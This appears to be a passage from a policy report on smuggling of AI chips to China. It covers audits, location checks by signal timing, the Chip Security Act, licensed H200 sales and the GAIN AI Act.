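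The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show why labels are not enough. According to the Washington Examiner, the defendants used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the warehouse's law firm during an inspection. They recommend checking everyone's credentials in advance and testing that the machines work. A secret cryptographic key can also identify a chip, and is much better evidence than a label.

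An inspector does not need to test every chip to discover a large diversion. If a fraction *m* of the chips is missing and the inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n***

When Nvidia counted Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, about 50,000 (37 per cent) were unaccounted for. If they really were missing, a random sample of ten would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For Company-1, which allegedly sent at least a fifth of its servers to China, a sample of 20 would have given about the same chance. Small thefts are much harder to find. If only 1 per cent of the chips are missing, an inspector has to test about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing.

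These results assume that the inspector chooses the serial numbers and that the operator has to produce the actual chips. A missing chip isn't proof of smuggling, since it may be in another building or away for repair. But a company that can't produce three or four out of ten sampled chips would need to explain where they are.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a version that requires no visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip in Shenzhen would be hard to return to Kuala Lumpur in time. The owner would lose little computing power, particularly if BIS lent out replacements. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year anyway. This method would also work for chips in storage, which matters for Megaspeed.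 But it would require a central register of chips and owners, as well as secure storage and trained staff at embassies.

Video inspections cost less than visits but are easier to fake. Avellar and Grunewald recommend unpredictable instructions from the auditor, cameras whose identity can be verified, and a physical visit if anything seems wrong. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a warning. It relied heavily on checking individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s, and later began using a much wider range of information about each country. Export investigators could similarly compare inspection results with customs records, company ownership and electricity use. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their power, and a hall full of non-working replicas would use very little.

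### What company statements can establish

A company attestation is a signed statement, such as a buyer's promise to use the chips itself and keep them in Malaysia. It is the cheapest of the checks and the easiest to pass by lying. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly prepared false records of this kind. Avellar and Grunewald give document checks their lowest rating for effectiveness and think such checks would work mainly against smugglers of low to moderate skill.

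Such statements have some legal value, because a buyer who signs a false one can't later say that nobody explained the rules, and prosecutors can show it to a jury. Signing one also makes an honest company work out where its chips are, which some may not otherwise do. But a signature doesn't prove that the statement is true.

Stronger customer checks, which banks call "know your customer" checks, look for the people behind a company. Exporters can use specialised services to search corporate records for links to firms on the Entity List. Such a search could have helped with Megaspeed, whose ownership C4ADS questioned using public records. But these checks happen before the sale, so they can't detect whether an acceptable buyer later sends the chips elsewhere.

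### Timing a signal from a chip

Location verification uses the time a message takes to reach a chip and return. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and uses the delay to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel in both directions, so

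**greatest distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2**

A round trip of one millisecond therefore puts the chip within 100 km of the server. The true distance is normally shorter, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign the number. If signing takes half a millisecond, a chip that answers after one millisecond is within 50 km. These delays cannot make the calculated limit too small.

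The table applies the formula to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km from Shenzhen.

| Round trip | Greatest distance | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | The chip is in or near Singapore, which includes Johor |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | The chip is not in mainland China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor with a slow connection |

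A fast answer can show that a chip is near a server, but a slow answer can also come from a nearby chip. This is not much of a problem in Singapore and Malaysia, where an answer within ten milliseconds is fast enough to rule out mainland China. It is a bigger problem in northern Vietnam because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a server there within about one millisecond to rule out China. Governments would therefore need more servers near China's borders than elsewhere.

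The method also can't locate chips in transit, or the hardware that Megaspeed may have had in storage, because a chip can't respond while it is in a box. A correct response from Johor doesn't show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company could be renting every chip in the building. Checking that requires an audit of the cloud firm's customers, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to be moderately effective.

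Determined operators can also interfere with the signals. Avellar and Grunewald would reduce this risk by adding servers and keeping a register of each chip's site. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware checks in which tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections, so that an inspector knows where to look. This is more realistic than expecting the checks to be tamper-proof.

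### Would timing have caught the known schemes?

In the Supermicro case, the main benefit of location checks would probably have been earlier detection. If Company-1 had been required to connect its servers and answer regular checks, thousands of chips would have stopped responding or responded too slowly soon after they left for China. The dummy servers could not have passed the checks, because a replica doesn't have the chip's secret key. Investigators might have learned of the problem within weeks. Company-1 could have said that the servers were still in storage, but if the licence set a deadline for installing them, that excuse would have worked only until then.

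The check would have helped less in the smallest cases. A university in Kunming that buys four processors from a local dealer is unlikely to cooperate with an American server, and the first owner may have disappeared by the time the chips stop responding. The check could still reveal which exporter or distributor sold them, and whether its customers often lost chips.

Some chips that stop responding will have failed rather than been smuggled. If American companies export 4 million AI chips a year, about a quarter of the world output JPMorgan expects for 2026, about 18,000 of them would fail within a year at the supercomputing centre's replacement rate. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 is 280,000 chips, more than 15 times as many. Network faults and construction delays would add many more false alarms. But ordinary failures are scattered, whereas the chips in a diverted shipment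 all stop responding at once, so BIS could begin with sites where hundreds of chips had stopped responding.

Someone would still have to investigate the tracking alerts, and the bureau is short of staff. Better alerts would be of limited use to investigators who can't handle the leads they already have, but they could use the alerts to identify which leads matter. An agent with a list of 2,000 unresponsive chips at one address has a better starting point than one with a tip about a suspicious broker.

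### Nvidia's location software

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a prototype of the timing method for the H100 and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communication between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs.

Customers can choose whether to use the software. A cloud firm in Malaysia could use it as a cheap way to show regulators and lenders that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler will decline. The software will therefore catch few dishonest companies unless Nvidia or the US government penalizes customers who refuse it, for example by serving them last.

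A mandatory system would not cost much. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Spread over 4 million exported chips, the higher server estimate is about $3 a chip, roughly the price of renting a B200 for 20 minutes. These estimates exclude the cost of investigating alarms and of any work data centres would have to do.

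### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would require some form of checking. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to the indictment a week earlier. The committee voted 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Neither the full House nor the Senate had voted on the bill, although some later accounts said Congress had passed it.

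The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) mentions site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, so the Act would not necessarily lead to location tracking.

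*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text and compares its deadlines with those in the original bill. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the comparison relies mainly on the wording of the two versions.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rules for reporting tampering or possible diversion | Within 180 days | Within one year |
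| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them suitable | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two years of the assessment |

If the president signed the March version of the Act in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones could arrive as late as the end of 2030. Wafer and memory supplies may have improved considerably by then, so the Act might do little for American and allied buyers during the present shortage, though it could still keep chips out of China afterwards. Commerce could also act before these deadlines.

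Rehman objects that the audits in the text are "periodic" rather than random, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. The sampling calculation above supports this objection because it holds only if the operator can't predict which chips the inspector will ask for. Commerce could fix this in its rules without waiting for Congress.

The text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Without such a record, random return requests would be hard to run and site audits would be less reliable.

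### The Act's status in December 2026

By the summer the Act's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by Huizenga, would have required Commerce to start assessing possible mechanisms on the day the law took effect. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's version would probably include the Act and two other chip bills. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee first endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

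The negotiated text, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it would require businesses to track their chips, give Congress power over advanced chip exports, and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news digest, identifies the tracking measure as the Chip Security Act. The deadlines and other terms may differ from those the committee approved in March.

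As of 9 December, the bill had not become law. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it that day, and the House could vote the same week. The Senate would then have to approve it. Techkoll mentions fears that congressional leaders will tie the bill to a stopgap budget, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

Shepardson and Freifeld attribute some of the recent momentum to reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. The episode led lawmakers to examine China's access to chips more closely, but it isn't evidence of whether tracking would work.

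### Is tracking feasible and affordable?

In November 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, even though the chip industry opposed the bill. Newsroom America published a summary of the report. Foster supports the bill, and this is one side's account of a private conversation. But the account is consistent with the H100 prototype and with Nvidia's decision to build its own location software, so it is hard to argue that chipmakers can't track their chips at all.

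The Act could be feasible and still not be a good idea. A chipmaker could reasonably worry about weakening its products' security, upsetting foreign customers or being blamed for every chip that stops reporting. Rehman suspects that industry pressure explains the longer deadlines. Engineers may also have needed more time, because a security flaw in software on millions of chips would be expensive to fix.

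The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to cost the government $12 million through 2031. Most of the annual cost would pay for ten new employees, at an average of $240,000 each. Ten may be too few if the alarms are frequent, though the estimate covers writing rules, handling licences and preparing reports, not a large programme of inspections.

The office calculates that giving information to the government would cost companies less than $214 million a year. The figure leaves out security mechanisms, which the office treats as a condition of getting a licence, so it is not an estimate of what tracking would cost the industry. Timed signals would be cheap compared with the chips, but regular site audits at hundreds of data centres might not be.

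### Privacy and the trust of allied buyers

A timed signal shows roughly where a chip is and whether it is running, without needing access to the customer's data, model or calculations. Site audits are more intrusive because inspectors see the building's layout and the number of machines. The most sensitive part of the Act may be the optional record of every chip's location and user. It would map allied countries' computing power, which would be valuable to foreign spies and might make an ally uncomfortable even if the record never leaked.

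Allied buyers may also fear that the US government could one day control chips that can report their location. Location checks alone can't switch a chip off. But Ansari describes proposals for hardware that would stop working without a valid licence, and the Act would have Commerce study stronger mechanisms after the basic ones. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to put into enough chips. A clear legal ban on remote shutdown would probably reassure buyers more than a promise from Nvidia would.

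Who runs the servers also matters. Nvidia could set them up fastest, but it profits from each sale and would be reporting on its own customers. An auditor that both governments trusted would be more credible to a German or Japanese buyer. Allies could run servers in their own countries and share only the results that suggest a chip has moved.

Buyers would accept more checking if they got something in return. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) argued that security mechanisms could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries, but that wording does not oblige Commerce to speed anything up. Commerce could still exempt companies from November's licence requirement for South-East Asia if they agreed to location checks and random returns. A Japanese company with a data centre in Singapore could then receive its chips sooner than it does now. Without the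 exemption, tracking would add to its paperwork without shortening the delay.

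## Would legal sales to China reduce smuggling, and at what cost to supply?

If Chinese companies could buy American chips legally, they would have less reason to pay smugglers. The United States has tried this twice, with the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in 2026. Beijing restricted imports both times, so neither attempt shows how many smuggled chips the legal ones would have replaced. Large legal sales would probably be a poor way to limit China's computing power, because the maximum that US rules seem to allow would add about twice as much as smugglers are estimated to have brought in during 2025.

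### The H20 in 2025

Smuggled chips that the *Financial Times* valued at more than $1 billion entered China between April and July 2025, while the H20 needed a licence. Buyers may have turned to smugglers because Washington had cut off legal sales of the H20.

The amounts fit this reading. Before April, Chinese companies spent more than $1 billion a month on H20s, which provided roughly 15,000 H100-equivalents monthly. Epoch AI converts the smuggled chips into about 44,000 H100-equivalents over three months, which is also about 15,000 a month.

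The dates give less support to a link with the H20 restriction. Prosecutors say $510 million of Supermicro servers began leaving for China in late April, within weeks of the new H20 requirement. Supermicro would first have had to approve the orders, build the machines and ship them through Taiwan, so the buyer probably placed most of the orders before the H20 was blocked. Some of these servers may be part of the newspaper's $1 billion, since its article repeatedly mentioned Supermicro. If all of them are, up to half of that sum had little to do with the H20.

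It is also hard to say whether smuggling rose. The $1 billion would have bought about 24,000 chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate for the last quarter of 2024 is about 56,000. The first figure covers only what reporters found and the second includes undetected smuggling, so comparing them can't show a rise or a fall. Epoch AI's model has more smuggling during the H20 block partly because Epoch AI assumed a higher ceiling on each vendor's sales for those months.

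Smugglers' customers mostly wanted chips other than the H20. Epoch AI assumes that 55 per cent of the chips in the $1 billion of smuggled goods were B200s. Nvidia had only recently begun to supply B200s in quantity, so smuggling would probably have grown in the spring of 2025 even with the H20 on sale. A company that wanted to run finished models could have made do with H20s, but one training a large model had good reason to pay more for B200s.

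The best evidence that legal sales reduce smuggling comes from July, when, according to Epoch AI, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall as Washington lifted the H20 license requirement. B200s were no easier to buy legally in July than in June, which suggests that some buyers saw the H20 as an alternative, though they may just have paused to see what Nvidia would offer. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the illegal market recovered. The episode modestly supports the idea that legal chips replace some smuggled ones, but it isn't enough to estimate how many.

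### The January 2026 rule

The second attempt covers stronger chips, up to the performance of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, a rival chip of similar age.

Two provisions of the January 2026 rule protect American supply. The first caps exports to China at half the total volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. IFP estimates from past sales that this would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. The cap is generous because it counts past sales. Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s outside China in the last quarter of 2025, so a cap based on that quarter would have allowed fewer than 12,000. The cap is also a poor indicator of whether Americans are waiting for chips.

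The second provision requires an exporter to certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips for American customers. IFP points out that the rule gives officials no method for checking this. An exporter could justify this certification much more easily for H200s in stock than for new ones, which compete with B200s for memory.

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) lists other conditions that concern security, namely third-party testing and protection against remote use by prohibited customers. The chips, made in Taiwan, must also enter the United States before going to China, and the US government collects a 25 per cent tariff on entry.

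### How many H200s have reached China?

Chinese buyers wanted far more H200s than either government would let them have. By January, according to IFP, they had reportedly ordered more than two million, which is at least twice the American cap. Washington approved ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If the other eight had the same allowance, the total would be one million.

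Beijing's limit was much lower. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. They also told companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland.

*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, even including those to Hong Kong. Sales then picked up, but they had stopped by November. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned that month, gave no reason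 and did not say whether sales would resume.

| Measure | Date | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| American licences for Nvidia and AMD chips | December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 879,000 |
| H200s received by ByteDance and Tencent on the mainland | By mid-August 2026 | About 10,000 each |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion, or about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each |
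| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | Early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s legally on the mainland, by Grunewald's estimate | November 2026 | About 40,000 |

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $27,000 each, they would have cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Earlier shipments can't easily explain the difference, because almost none of the chips had arrived by mid-July. Nor can unlicensed storage, because American controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. Nvidia may have delivered chips that it had not yet counted as sold, or sold some through server makers whose purchases it records elsewhere. Reuters's two sources may also have been wrong about the number. Nvidia's sales figure is more reliable because the company reported it to investors.

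If the larger number is right, the chips in Hong Kong have almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, going by Epoch AI's median estimate. Hong Kong's shortage of electricity would keep most of them idle.

By early December, Chinese customers had legally bought about 90,000 H200s, according to Nvidia's figures, and perhaps 40,000 had entered the mainland. That is a small fraction of what Washington approved. Beijing can keep the legal supply too small to compete with smugglers, whatever Washington decides.

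### Has smuggling changed?

There is no full estimate of smuggling for 2026, so prices are the best available sign of a change. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), around three times the price a year earlier, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. At the licensed price, the eight chips would cost $216,000. Blackwell servers were on offer for more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million).

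Actual sale prices may be lower. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which is on the US Entity List, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000. That was about 40 per cent below the price per chip implied by the server, but still more than twice the licensed price. EconoTimes notes that the procurement record doesn't confirm delivery or show where the cards came from.

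The price of an H200 rose, though it should have fallen if legal sales had met much of the demand. The legal route had therefore not relieved China's shortage by October. The higher price doesn't show whether more or fewer chips were smuggled, since it could have risen because buyers wanted more, because prosecutors had broken up large suppliers, or both.

High prices make smuggling harder to deter. A smuggler who pays $500,000 for a Blackwell server, spends another 20 per cent on moving it and sells it for $3 million would break even even if the authorities stopped 80 per cent of shipments. The smugglers in the Taiwanese case, who allegedly lost 43 per cent of their servers, could therefore still have made a large profit at those prices. Dealers take part of the final price, so the actual break-even point is lower. The quoted prices also make the valuation of $4 million to $5 million per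 server in that case less surprising.

Some H200s may be entering mainland China in breach of Beijing's rules. Reuters' sources said that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. Carrying an H200 past Chinese customs after it was sold under an American licence would break Chinese import rules, but it would not necessarily be smuggling in the sense used here. Finding an H200 in Shenzhen therefore does not establish whether American or Chinese rules were broken.

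The next few months may offer a better test of whether legal access reduces smuggling. Nvidia has stopped licensed sales, and since November American rules have also restricted large-scale renting, which BIS (2026) presented as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. If legal access does reduce smuggling, these changes should increase it. Nvidia's halt in South-East Asia will make the result harder to interpret, because it also cuts the supply of chips to smugglers.

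### How many smuggled chips would legal sales have to replace?

Whether legal sales are worth allowing depends on how many smuggled chips each legal one replaces. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent and a B200 as about 2.5. If each licensed H200 prevents the smuggling of *r* B200s, the change in China's computing power is

**change per licensed H200 = 1 − 2.5*r* H100-equivalents**

China gains computing power unless *r* is at least 0.4, meaning that every ten legal H200s replace at least four smuggled B200s.

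Selling China one million H200s, the most the American cap allows, would increase its total computing power even if the sales ended smuggling. To leave the total unchanged, they would have to replace 400,000 smuggled B200s, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in only 280,000 chips of all kinds in 2025. Ending all of that year's smuggling would have removed 480,000 H100-equivalents, while the legal sales would have added a million. At Beijing's reported limit of 200,000 H200s, legal sales would have to replace 80,000 B200s, more than half the Blackwell chips estimated to have been smuggled in 2025.

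Legal sales seem unlikely to reduce smuggling, because legal and illegal chips largely go to different customers. The US government approved sales to ten companies, mostly large ones that can also rent chips abroad. The alleged customers in the December indictment include a conglomerate with military ties. A university on the Entity List has little prospect of getting a licence. No public evidence shows that ByteDance was buying smuggled chips, but if it was, it may have bought fewer because it received 10,000 H200s.

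Prices suggest that some customers would switch to licensed H200s if they could. Per H100-equivalent, the Blackwell server on offer costs about a million yuan if it holds eight B200s, and the H200 server costs about 750,000 yuan. Buyers are apparently willing to pay a third more for the same computing power in a newer chip. But a licensed H200, at $27,000 before the rest of the server, is so much cheaper than either that a buyer who could get one would often choose it.

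When Nvidia sells China an H200 from unwanted stock, American and allied buyers lose no supply, and they gain if the sale prevents any smuggling. But making a new H200 for China can displace up to three-quarters of a B200, and the sale would have to prevent almost that much smuggling to leave those buyers no worse off.

Suppose Nvidia sold one million H200s to China, 700,000 from its late-2025 stock and 300,000 newly made. If memory limits production, making the new chips could deprive other buyers of up to 225,000 B200s, or about 560,000 H100-equivalents. Ending all smuggling would return 400,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents to those buyers in 2026, assuming smuggling would otherwise have continued at its 2025 rate. If wafers were the limit instead, other buyers would lose closer to 375,000 H100-equivalents, so they could come out slightly ahead, but only if all smuggling stopped.

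Legal sales are easier to justify if the programme is small and uses up old stock. Nvidia could have met Beijing's limit of 200,000 chips several times over without the new H200s it made in early 2026. But selling even old stock to China may reduce American supply, because some American cloud companies would probably have bought the chips at the Chinese price of $27,000. At late November's rent of $6.53 an hour, an H200 bought at that price earns it back in less than six months, before electricity and other running costs.

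The RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, may matter more than the H200. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October. Graphics cards generally don't need high-bandwidth memory, but they do need wafers and ordinary memory, so an order this large could still reduce supply to other buyers.

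### The GAIN AI Act

Under the January rule, the exporter says whether Americans will go short of chips. The GAIN AI Act would instead have given American buyers a right of first refusal, so a company could sell advanced chips to China only after offering them to those buyers on the same terms.

The Senate included a version in the annual defence bill it passed in October 2025. Early text applied to foreign buyers more generally, so German or Japanese companies, like Chinese ones, could have had to wait behind American buyers. The House version, Representative John Moolenaar's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), applies the right only to sales to countries of concern, which include China, Hong Kong and Macau, and to companies based in those countries, wherever they operate.

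An exporter would have to give public notice of at least 15 days. An American buyer who responded would get preference if it asked to buy on the terms offered to the Chinese customer and took real steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days. The exporter would also have to certify that:

- it had no backlog of American orders for the chip or a comparable one
- it could not foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or reducing production for Americans, over the next 12 months
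- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

BIS would have to refuse any application without the certificate. If several American companies wanted the same chips, the government could not choose between them.

The bill does not define "comparable", and whether Nvidia could have sold the H200 under it would have depended on that word. In late 2025 Nvidia had plenty of H200s in stock but a long backlog of orders for Blackwells. If a B200 is comparable to an H200, Nvidia could not have signed. Otherwise, the sale could have gone ahead, provided that Americans could also buy at $27,000. The bill would also have covered the H20, because its threshold includes memory speed as well as arithmetic.

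| | January 2026 rule | House version of the GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it applies to | Chips up to about the strength of an H200 | All advanced data-centre chips |
| How it protects American buyers | A certificate from the exporter | Public notice, first refusal and a certificate |
| Limit on volume | Half of American volume | None |
| Protection for allied buyers | None | None |
| Status | In force since 15 January 2026 | Not law |

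The House version no longer puts allied buyers behind American ones, but it gives them no priority over Chinese buyers. If no American buyer responds within the notice period, the exporter may sell to China while a Japanese company is still waiting. The bill would also let American firms that BIS designates as trusted send chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence, if they passed annual checks and kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. This exemption would cover a trusted American firm's data centre in Munich but not a German firm's.

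The final defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 left out the GAIN AI Act. Part of the idea returned in the January 2026 rule's certificate, which IFP links to the same bipartisan effort. Congress has since concentrated on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let it review and block exports of advanced chips to China, much as it can with large arms sales. The pending defence bill would give Congress power over such exports, but published accounts of its chip measures do not mention first refusal for American buyers.

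### Should American buyers come first?

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act argue that an American company should not have to wait behind a Chinese one for an American chip. Their evidence became stronger in March 2026, after the bill had failed, when Huang said that he expected Nvidia to sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and that "we are going to be short" of what customers wanted. If no shortage exists, the bill would do little more than delay sales to China by a few weeks, because American buyers would decline the chips.

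Nvidia opposed the bill in 2025, saying that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem. That was probably close to true at the time for H200s already in its warehouses, but it is much less convincing for new ones. However, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed chip sales to China made up only 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter, so banning them would have done little to shorten anyone's wait.

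Another objection is practical. A Chinese customer that ordered 10,000 chips would have to wait at least two weeks to learn whether an American buyer wanted them, and longer if one did. It might lose the order after planning a data centre around it. That would give customers good reason to look for a supplier that can promise delivery, which in China would usually be Huawei.

This is the larger worry for the White House, which also opposed the bill. Officials who favour exports argue that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American hardware and software and denies revenue to Chinese chipmakers. Reuters reports that the H200 still has capabilities that Chinese chips lack, particularly with Nvidia's software. IFP estimates that the exports allowed under the January rule could give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could make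 in 2026. Huawei could not have replaced that much computing power quickly.

But the experience of 2026 counts against the argument, because Beijing kept most of the chips out after Washington allowed their sale. When the first H200s arrived in August, James judged that it was already too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market. Beijing reportedly allows H200s for training but reserves inference for Chinese processors. That policy would give Chinese companies the American chips they most need while protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition in inference. Sales on those terms would create some dependence on American chips, but Beijing would control the extent of it.

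A right of first refusal for American buyers would not stop smuggling, because a front company in Malaysia doesn't apply for a licence to sell to China. It could slightly increase smuggling by making legal purchases slower and less certain. But it would let American buyers show whether they wanted the chips, instead of leaving Nvidia to report their demand. BIS could get much of that benefit under the existing rule by requiring exporters to publish the price and quantity offered to China, and it could let allied buyers respond too.
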